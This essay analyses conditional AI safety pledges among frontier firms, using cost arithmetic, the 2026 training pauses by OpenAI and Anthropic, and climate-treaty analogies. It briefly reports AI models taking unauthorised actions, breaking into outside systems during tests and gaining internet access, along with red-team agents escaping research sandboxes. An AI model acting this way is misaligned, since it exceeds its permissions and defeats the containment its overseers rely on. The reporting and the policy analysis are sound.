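Confidentiality can prevent a firm from using what it learns about a rival, even when the law allows firms to share the information. If OpenAI found a weakness at a rival through a confidential testing agreement, it might not be able to publish the evidence that its clause requires, and outsiders would have to take its word for the comparison.

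## What each anchor costs and whether rivals follow

Even a firm that knows where its rivals stand has to decide whether it can afford its pledge. The direct cost is the money, computing power and staff time that safeguards use. Delaying a new model also postpones the income and research it would bring. The firm may also lose customers and its technical lead to rivals who spend less on safety. That competitive loss depends on the gap between the firm and its rivals, so it can change even if the firm's own safeguards stay the same.

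### The cost in safety levels

If each safety level costs about the same to add, the leader anchor is the most expensive for the group. It requires 19 more levels in total, while the median anchor and a fixed floor of 5 each require 4, and the least-careful anchor requires none.

These totals cover only direct costs. If A, B, C and D all rise to 9, none of them becomes less competitive against the others. If only C signs, it pays for 4 more levels and then competes with three firms whose safeguards are much cheaper.

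The next table shows how much more careful C would be than its middle rival under each pledge. It counts only C's four rivals, uses two-sided rules, and assumes C does no more than its pledge requires. A negative number means C may be less careful than its middle rival.

| Levels of C's rivals | Least-careful anchor | Median anchor | Leader anchor | Fixed floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 9 (today) | −3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
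| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A fixed floor costs most when rivals weaken their safeguards. Suppose each level of safeguards costs C $10 million a year to run, and C loses $20 million a year in sales for every level it stands above its middle rival. With a floor of 5, C's cost is $50 million a year as long as its middle rival is at 5 or higher. If all its rivals fall to 0, the same safeguards cost C $150 million a year, including $100 million in lost sales, because its rivals can spend their savings on lower prices or faster research. A pledge to match the least careful rival would let C fall to 0 too and avoid both the running costs and the lost sales.

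The worst case for a leader pledge is a single careful rival in an otherwise careless industry. If E stays at 9 while the others fall to 0, the pledge costs C $270 million a year, with $90 million going to run the safeguards and $180 million lost in sales. If E falls too, a two-sided leader pledge costs nothing, but the floor still costs $150 million.

Delay works in a similar way. If C is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival and delays a model by 6 weeks, its lead shrinks to 7 weeks. If the rival also delays by 6 weeks, C keeps its full lead and loses only the postponed income.

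### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or withheld work several times in 2026. The table lists the main cases and the reasons the companies gave. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model by rewarding good results.

| When | What the company did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic held back its Mythos model | It considered Mythos too dangerous for the public |
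| Summer | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity |
| By 1 September | Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Its models had taken unauthorised actions |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
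| Autumn | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not yet meet its safety standards |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first |

#### OpenAI's figures

The best-known figure is OpenAI's 20 per cent for monitoring, which is easy to misread. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses a narrower base, roughly 20 per cent of "the inference compute being monitored", meaning compute used to run a model rather than to adjust its weights. The overhead also varies a good deal between kinds of work.

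A firm with fixed computing power therefore loses less than the earlier calculation suggested, unless it monitors everything. If m is the share of its computing that it monitors, the work it can still do is:

remaining work = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2m)

If the firm monitors everything, it can do 83 per cent of its former work. If it monitors half, it can do 91 per cent, and if it monitors a quarter, 95 per cent. OpenAI did not say what share it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out the total cost. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek. That leaves the company to absorb it through lower profits or less research.

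OpenAI's work to secure its research systems was probably expensive too. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. In mid-August, many projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

The September pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October.

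The cost of withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest to estimate because nobody knows how much the model would have earned. OpenAI did have another model to sell by November, when Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* compared a new Google model with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

#### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic disclosed its training delay to investors a month before Amodei announced it to the public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, its share prospectus described a delay of more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and cause it to fall behind competitors.

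In the November essay, Amodei added alignment as a reason. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also promised to extend it if necessary. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he acknowledged in the essay's notes that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay.

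A six-week delay also postpones more progress when progress is fast. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If that speed applied to all the postponed work, a six-week delay would hold back as much progress as a delay of 8 to 18 weeks would have a year ago. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so this conversion is very rough.

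The income lost by delaying a release may be small for a company as rich as Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.8 billion for every six weeks. If the next model would have raised that by a tenth, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $780 million, or 0.6 per cent of the roughly $132 billion Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The loss would be much larger if customers switched to a rival during the delay and stayed there.

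Fixed computing costs make a delay more expensive. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. A delay that leaves rented computers idle therefore wastes money, although Anthropic can use at least some of them for smaller experiments or for customers.

#### What outsiders can check

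Outsiders can see when a company releases a model and can read the accounts in its prospectus, but they can't tell when it originally planned to start a training run, how much of its computing it monitors, or what a withheld model would have earned.

The prospectus is better evidence than a blog post because a false statement in it carries legal risk. For this reason, even Tech Trenches, which is very sceptical of Anthropic, accepts that the company probably moved something. But the dates come only from Anthropic.

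### Whether rivals followed

It would be good evidence of imitation if a rival slowed down soon after another firm did, gave up something valuable by doing so, and had not had an incident of its own. The events of 2026 provide very little such evidence.

OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic announced its own pauses within weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), product teams stopped developing new features, and reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work. The timing looks like imitation, but Anthropic had reason to take these steps even if OpenAI had done nothing,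 because its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was also a response to its own incident. It came eight days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and his essay may have made a pause easier to defend, but the research model's internet access is enough to explain the decision.

By contrast, Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had caused Anthropic's November delay. In June, as Gizmodo reported, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In November it accepted a short delay without that condition.

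OpenAI's troubles may have made Anthropic's delay easier to accept. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), points out that OpenAI had already had to slow down by about the same amount. OpenAI's two dated pauses add up to 25 days, and it had also held back its largest run. If Anthropic took this into account, its delay was partly conditional on a rival's conduct, even without a formal pledge. That is speculation, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which a firm loses least from a delay when its rivals are delaying too.

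#### Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Google kept releasing models. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon at about the time OpenAI resumed training, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another on 18 November. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

Frequent releases do not prove that Google's safeguards are weak. Google says Neon has the same protections against severe misuse as Carbon, an earlier model in the family, and it planned to offer Neon's cybersecurity version only to trusted defenders. Punto Informatico reports that Google also limited Argon to selected organisations. Google may have copied this practice from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have released some models to selected partners first. It also could not rule out that Argon was approaching Google's critical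 levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which gave it its own reason to limit access.

Google must also have trained its autumn models before Anthropic announced the November delay. A better test would be whether Google postpones its next large training run. Outsiders may never find out, because a company that starts a run on time has no reason to announce it.

OpenAI replied to the November delay within hours. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. Tech Trenches notes that their statement had no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Neither account mentions a matching delay at OpenAI, though a few days is too short to judge.

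The evidence about Meta and xAI is much thinner. eWeek reports that Meta, like Anthropic, has disclosed that its models accessed real organisations during tests, so any slowdown at Meta could be a response to its own problems. xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether such a secretive company had changed its training schedule.

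Rivals have so far been quicker to copy promises than delays. OpenAI accepted Anthropic's idea of embedded evaluators within a day, but pledging to admit outsiders is far easier than going weeks without training. This difference matters most for a pledge tied to the most careful firm. If five firms had made that pledge, and a delay counted as a safeguard, Anthropic's six-week delay would have required the other four to delay for six weeks too. Without such a pledge, Anthropic had no assurance that any of them would slow down. A pledge tied to the median would have required no delay from them either, because one firm's delay doesn't change what the middle firm does.

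Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". A rival that can't predict how long a pause will last, or confirm it is happening, has little reason to match it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length. Her definition suits safety work, which rarely finishes on a set date, but it makes a pause harder for rivals to copy or check.

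### What a careful firm gets back

Customers may prefer a company they trust. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes says a safety failure could expose Anthropic to legal liability and tighter regulation, slow its deployments and lose it the trust of business customers. Any AI company benefits from avoiding these losses, and one whose brand depends on safety probably benefits more. But Rolfes is making a judgement about risk and doesn't measure how many customers a company gains or keeps by adopting a safeguard.

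A careful firm also can't fully protect its reputation by itself. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, in a passage quoted by Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Suppose five firms each have a 10 per cent yearly chance of such an incident. The chance of at least one is 41 per cent. If one firm cuts its own chance to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one falls only to 36 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.98). That firm pays for the whole improvement but is still exposed to incidents at the other four.

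Effects on recruitment are even harder to measure. Amodei bases his claim that responsible practices attract staff on his own experience with candidates. OpenAI's summer pause did not obviously help the company keep people, since Axios reported in the same week that OpenAI's head of ethics and several safety leaders had recently left. But people leave jobs for many reasons, so these departures are very weak evidence about the pause's effect.

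A firm with strong safeguards is also better prepared for regulation. In the earlier example, C pays $150 million a year to stay at level 5 while its rivals are at 0. If a law requires level 5 of everyone, C's cost drops to $50 million because its rivals can no longer undercut it. The sooner C expects such a law, the easier it is to justify the extra $100 million a year. Tech Trenches describes a less admirable advantage: a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing and waiting periods much more easily than a newcomer can.

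The effect on liability depends on which rule courts and lawmakers adopt. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Under that rule, a careful company would have a better defence than a careless one. Being careful would help much less if every developer had to pay for harm regardless of fault, though having fewer accidents could still save the company money.

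These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the drawbacks. They may also take years to arrive, whereas a firm loses computing power and development time immediately. A company with plenty of cash can wait for the benefits, but one short of money may have to drop the safeguard before they arrive.

### How little a self-timed delay might cost

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has no real choice. Cases in which the company sets its own timetable are the hardest to judge.

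Tech Trenches argues that the six-week delay in November may have done Anthropic very little harm. Nobody outside saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to proceed. Customers still got new products, because the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The delay also looks modest beside the four months earlier in the year when Anthropic kept Mythos back, which Amodei said had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

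The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for capabilities research has the same weakness, because safety work is exempt and the company decides which work counts as safety. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic has not promised to publish a log of which projects used the model during the wait.

A reader called Archimedes raises another possibility in the comments on StanislavKrym's post. Anthropic may have finished one round of pretraining and needed the time and computing power for the later stages, in which case it would have waited anyway and given up almost nothing by pausing. Another reader, Jacob Young, replies that someone would probably expose the company if it used a public pause as cover for racing ahead. That is some protection against an outright lie, but an employee would have much less to expose if Anthropic had only described a wait it needed anyway as a sacrifice.

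Anthropic's share price doesn't settle how much the delay cost the company. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors apparently did not regard the delay as a disaster. But the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors had also been able to read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier.

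Recent sales aren't much help in judging what a pause costs a company either. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when OpenAI paused training twice, which suggests that a short pause need not ruin a company. But OpenAI was selling models it had already trained. Any loss from the pauses would appear later, when its next models arrived late or did worse against rivals.

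The sceptics have shown that outsiders can't verify the cost, but they haven't shown that there was none. Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt by letting METR, which already has staff inside the company, confirm the original training schedule and report how the company used its computing power during the delay.

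## Pledges that combine a fixed floor with a conditional part

A firm does not have to choose between a fixed floor and a pledge tied to its rivals. It can promise a minimum that it will keep whatever happens, and a higher level that it will keep only while enough rivals do:

required level = the higher of the fixed floor and the conditional anchor

Suppose the five firms, A to E, are at levels 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 and sign a pledge to meet a fixed floor of 3 or the industry median, whichever is higher. The median is 5, so the pledge requires 5. If A, B and C then break their promises and fall to 1, the median also falls to 1. D and E must still meet the floor of 3, even if the other three fall to 0.

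The table compares this with simpler pledges. The last column shows the sum of all five safety levels if D and E then go as low as a two-sided rule allows.

| Pledge | Required level today | After A, B and C fall to 1 | Total of the five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median only | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Floor of 3 only | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Floor of 3 with a median top-up | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Floor of 5 only | 5 | 5 | 13 |

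The combined pledge is as demanding as a median pledge when rivals are careful, and it protects as much as a floor of 3 when they aren't. In the earlier example, C paid $10 million a year for each safety level and lost $20 million in sales for each level above its middle rival. If all C's rivals fall to 0, the combined pledge costs C $90 million a year, compared with $150 million for a floor of 5 and nothing for a median pledge alone.

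Anthropic's current policy has roughly this form, since it sets out what the company will do alone and adds commitments that depend on competitors. Such a pledge is weak if the firm can fall back to its floor whenever nobody can tell what rivals are doing, because the firm then has a reason not to look very hard. A better rule would hold the firm to the last confirmed industry median until someone shows that the median has changed.

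### The European Union's 20 and 30 per cent

The clearest historical case of a combined pledge comes from climate policy. In March 2007 the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet, committed the EU to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. It offered to cut them by 30 per cent as part of a global agreement if other developed countries committed themselves to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately, given their responsibilities and means.

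The EU never moved to 30 per cent. The Copenhagen summit of December 2009 ended without binding targets. The United States offered a cut of about 17 per cent from 2005, or about 4 per cent below 1990, subject to legislation that the Senate never passed. Japan offered 25 per cent below 1990, but only if all the major economies joined a fair agreement with ambitious targets. Australia promised 5 per cent unconditionally and up to 25 per cent if others did enough. Several governments were therefore waiting for each other, so none of their conditional offers could take effect first.

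Cost doesn't fully explain why the EU stayed at 20 per cent. In 2010 the European Commission calculated that the recession had cut the yearly cost of the 20 per cent target from €70 billion to €48 billion, and that a 30 per cent target would cost €81 billion. That was only €11 billion more than governments had originally accepted for the lower target. But the Commission judged that other countries had not met the conditions, and some member states, especially Poland, opposed going further alone. In 2012 the EU took on 20 per cent for the second period of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, and left the 30 per cent offer open.

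The EU's emissions were about a quarter below the 1990 level by 2019 and about 31 per cent below it in 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the economy. The EU easily beat its floor of 20 per cent and reached the conditional target of 30 per cent without ever having committed to it. It kept the floor through a failed summit and a financial crisis, probably in large part because it had written the floor into law in 2009. An AI company's floor has no legal backing unless a government provides it.

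The conditional part had two faults that an AI pledge could repeat. The word "comparable" left room for argument, even though the Commission suggested ways to measure it, such as income per head and past emissions cuts. The offer was also all or nothing, so a rival that improved a little got nothing in return. The EU could have promised to raise its own cut by one percentage point for every two points by which the average cut elsewhere exceeded 10 per cent. An average of 14 per cent would then have raised the EU's cut from 20 to 22 per cent.

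The high floor may have weakened the EU's bargaining position too, because other governments knew it would deliver the first 20 points whatever they did. A firm with a floor of 3 and a top-up to 5 likewise has only the two levels above its floor to offer its rivals. Making a promise the public can rely on means giving up some leverage, but that matters less if rivals weren't going to respond anyway.

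### Binding everyone to the lowest proposal

If everyone makes their conditional offers at the same time, no one has to wait for someone else to go first. Under a common commitment, each member of a group proposes a level for the whole group, and the lowest proposal binds them all. This rule has raised cooperation in experiments, even though it resembles tying the pledge to the least careful rival.

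Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, had people negotiate contributions to a shared project. Participants differed in how much they gained from the project and how much contributing cost them, and nobody had to take part. In one treatment, each person committed only to their own contribution. In another, they negotiated a common commitment that could require different amounts from different people. In the third, they negotiated a single contribution that applied to everyone. The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation, although people with such different costs might have gained more from a tailored deal. The result supports the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that climate negotiators should bargain over one common carbon price.

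In *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm compared voluntary giving with coalitions that people could choose to join but whose rules bound members. One coalition required the contribution that was best for its members as a whole, and few people joined it. Another required less, which in theory should have attracted more members but did not. The best results came when each member suggested a minimum contribution and the lowest suggestion became binding. More people joined, and they contributed more. How a group set its terms apparently mattered as well as how demanding the terms were.

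#### Why the lowest proposal can be a high one

The earlier arithmetic explains why this works. Suppose that each time a firm goes up a safety level, it loses 3 units and all five firms, itself included, gain 1. If the firms have a common commitment, and C proposes 5 while the others all propose 6, everyone is bound to 5, the lowest proposal. If C raises its proposal to 6, all five go up a level, and C loses 3 units but gains 5. If another firm has made the lowest proposal, C's makes no difference. C can therefore never lose by proposing the level it would like everyone to have.

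This happens because the commitment is binding, so no firm can propose 6 and then deliver 4, and because the proposals are simultaneous, so no firm can wait to see what the others do and settle slightly below them. That kind of matching with a shortfall gradually reduced contributions in the repeated experiments.

A clause like OpenAI's has neither feature. It lets a firm lower its level after a rival has done so, but it doesn't require anyone to match a firm that raises its level. If C rises from 5 to 6 among firms with such clauses, it gives up 3 and gains 1. If it drops a level, it gains 3 and loses 1 at once, and it loses more only if the others also drop. Only the threat of retaliation then restrains C, and that threat works under the conditions described earlier. With a common commitment, a lower proposal from C would bring everyone's level down immediately and for certain, so C would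 lose 5 to gain 3.

The common commitment is weak because the least willing firm sets the level for everyone. Suppose A gains only 0.5 units from each firm's safeguard. For each level that all five firms added, A would give up 3 units and gain 2.5, so it proposes 0 and everyone is bound to 0. A fixed floor limits the damage, because firms that have each promised a floor of level 3 stay there whatever A proposes. The other four firms could also leave A out. Each would then give up 3 units and gain 4 for every level they added, so they would still benefit.

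Someone would also need to enforce the AI companies' commitment, as the experimenters did in the laboratory. The obvious way is a contract between the companies, but a contract to hold back models carries the antitrust risk that Felstead describes, and a law would avoid that risk.

### How many rivals must join

The trigger determines whether the group can proceed without A. A conditional pledge can take effect when every rival, a stated number of rivals, or particular firms have joined. The table uses the same safeguard, with a cost of 3 and a benefit of 1 to each of the five firms.

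| Firms taking part | Gain to each participant | Gain to each firm outside | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | – | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

If the pledge needs all five firms, a firm that refuses gets 0 and one that joins gets 2, so every firm that values the safeguard this much should join. But a single firm that doesn't value it, or whose conduct nobody can verify, blocks the agreement.

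A quorum of four makes the agreement much easier to start. If each of C's four rivals is 80 per cent likely to join, independently of the others, the chance that all four join is 41 per cent, and the chance that at least three join is 82 per cent. But the quorum also gives each firm a reason to want to be the one left outside. If three others have joined, C gains 1 by becoming the fourth, but if all four have joined, C gets 4 by staying out and only 2 by joining. If the firms all wait for the others to join, the quorum may never form.

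A quorum that counts only the number of firms could also be met by four cautious firms while the one with the most capable model stays outside. The Kyoto Protocol dealt with this problem by counting emissions as well as countries. It came into force once 55 countries had ratified it, provided that the developed countries among them accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 per cent, stayed out. That left about 64 per cent, of which Russia had 17, so the others could not reach 55 without Russia. This gave Russia great bargaining power until it ratified in late 2004. An AI quorum weighted by computing power or number of users would give its largest members the same kind of power.

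Naming the firms makes the trigger easiest to check. If C's pledge takes effect when D and E have joined, C needs evidence about only two companies. If each has an 80 per cent chance of joining and they decide independently, the chance that both join is 64 per cent. But the list goes out of date when a new developer catches up or a named one falls behind, and either named firm can keep the pledge from taking effect by not joining.

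OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. One such project is enough to trigger the promise, so a careless company cannot block it by refusing to take part. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close to succeeding, and it could easily avoid the obligation by deciding that no rival qualifies.

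### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did is harder to classify. Tech Trenches takes "others" to mean every rival, and at the time dismissed the statement as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The reported wording does not specify whether all other developers must slow down or only some, who would verify the slowdown, or how much Anthropic would slow in return. An expectation is also weaker than a promise, since a company that wrongly predicts its own behaviour has not broken its word.

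A trigger that required every rival to join would probably not lead Anthropic to stop altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, and presumes he would still oppose one. If so, Anthropic's objection does not depend on its rivals, and no trigger could remove it.

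The same passage contains what could be an unconditional promise. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The promise does not depend on what rivals do, but only Anthropic can say what it believes. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover that it was wrong.

#### Pachocki's common limits

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of trigger. He wants developers to commit to common limits on model capabilities and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

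Pachocki would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. A lower score means better predictions. He gives the scores as logarithms, which the table converts into the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the token that came next. The conversion assumes he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

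| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Models that Pachocki expects to have further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Small changes in the score have come with very large changes in ability. Pachocki does not know what the next abilities will be, and sees this as a reason to agree on a limit before any developer reaches them. Such a limit would work as a fixed floor for the whole industry, because it doesn't move when a rival weakens its safety standards. The conditional part is whether enough companies sign, and he does not specify how many are needed.

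Pachocki is open about perplexity's faults as a measure. Developers test on different text, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. The most serious problem is that training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have stopped very little of that progress. Pachocki would therefore use other measurements too, though each one would give companies another thing to dispute.

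According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing. Amodei has since called the measure a step towards a common yardstick, as Diario TI reports, but he did not agree to a limit.

#### Altman and Brockman's statement

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

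OpenAI's statement has both a fixed and a conditional part. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and it attaches no condition about rivals to this promise. It presents shared standards as the way to keep careful companies from losing ground to the rest. The fixed part does not specify what would count as surrendering control, so outsiders could hardly tell whether OpenAI had kept this promise. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

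OpenAI also admits that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. This is a strong argument for shared standards, and it suggests that OpenAI would struggle to use its own competitor clause, which requires it to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

#### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei would use a law to determine who takes part. He proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He also wants regulators to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but his essay gives no values for those thresholds.

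A law solves the problem of triggers for the companies it covers. None of them has to wait for the others to sign or find out whether they have kept their word, because the regulator does the checking. Until there is such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, which Amodei concedes is much less. Together these amount to a combined pledge:

required wait = the longer of 14 days and whatever the law demands

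However, the 14-day wait is not a firm floor, because Anthropic could end it without breaking a promise. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

An American law would also leave out Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two successive 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if they stopped all progress, but the real loss would be smaller because developers could continue other work during the waits. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI wants an international body that could slow AI development. Such a body could in principle cover both countries. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not say in its November statement what governments would do.

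Some critics would drop conditions altogether. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would work as a very high fixed floor, but it would have to define which AI humans can control, a question Altman and Brockman leave to society.

### Clauses that resist a downward ratchet

A floor limits how far a firm's level of care can fall, but the conditional part of the pledge can still let it fall to a lower level above the floor and stay there. For example, firms at 5 might drop to 3 when the median falls and then remain at 3 permanently. Four kinds of clause would make this less likely, but each has a drawback.

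#### Easier movement up than down

A firm could promise to rise as soon as the median rises, but to come down by only one level every six months. Suppose C is at 5, with a floor of 3 and a median top-up, and all its rivals fall to 1. C stays at 5 for six months, spends the next six at 4, and then drops to 3. If its rivals recover within the first six months, C stays at 5, so no other firm can cite a decline by C as a reason for its own.

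On the earlier figures, C would pay $70 million in the first year if it could drop to 3 at once. With the slower descent, it would pay $65 million for the first half and $50 million for the second, or $115 million in total, so the clause costs C an extra $45 million. This extra cost is highest when rivals have fallen furthest. The clause could also make C reluctant to try a new safeguard, since C would have to keep running it for months even if it worked badly. An exemption for safeguards on trial would help, provided the firm announced the trial and its end date beforehand.

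#### Outside confirmation

The pledge could require someone other than the firm to confirm that rivals have weakened their safety practices before the firm weakens its own. Only downward changes need this check, because a firm that wrongly thinks its rivals have improved does the public no harm by improving too.

Confirmation takes time. If all C's rivals have fallen to level 1, each month at level 5 costs C $5 million more than a month at level 3, so a four-month investigation costs $20 million on top of the auditor's fee. The auditor also needs access to the rivals. A firm that has weakened its safeguards can refuse, and C must then either stay at level 5 or act on poorer evidence. If C stays, a secretive rival can keep it at a disadvantage indefinitely. Mowshowitz asks who would carry out the audits Amodei proposes and who would decide what is good enough, and a pledge would have to specify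 both in advance.

#### Expiry of any relaxation

With a six-month limit like the one suggested earlier for OpenAI's clause, a firm that did nothing would return to its earlier level of safeguards. To keep the weaker safeguard, executives would have to defend it twice a year, which is awkward if the facts have changed.

Expiry has a loophole when several firms relax together. Suppose all five have dropped to 3. At each renewal, C can truthfully report that the median is still 3, because the other four have renewed too. The firms can then use each other's relaxations to justify their own for as long as they like. To close the loophole, they could give every relaxation the same expiry date and agree not to cite a rival's expiring relaxation as a reason to renew. Each firm would then have to go back up unless it had a reason that did not depend on the others.

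The drawback is that a firm can never fully dismantle a safeguard it has relaxed, because it has to keep some of the staff and systems ready. Customers may also see safeguards switch on and off every few months. If staying ready costs 40 per cent as much as running the safeguard, C saves only $6 million a year in running costs for each level it gives up, not $10 million. The smaller saving makes relaxation less tempting, which helps the public, but it also gives less relief to a firm that is really short of money.

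#### A duty to restore the earlier level

A duty to restore requires a firm to return to its old level within a set time after the reason for the relaxation has gone, whereas expiry takes effect on a set date. The duty to restore would fix the worst fault of tying pledges to the least careful firm, which is that firms that had followed A down to 0 could stay there after A recovered. A's recovery would oblige them to return too, because A's fall was their stated reason for dropping.

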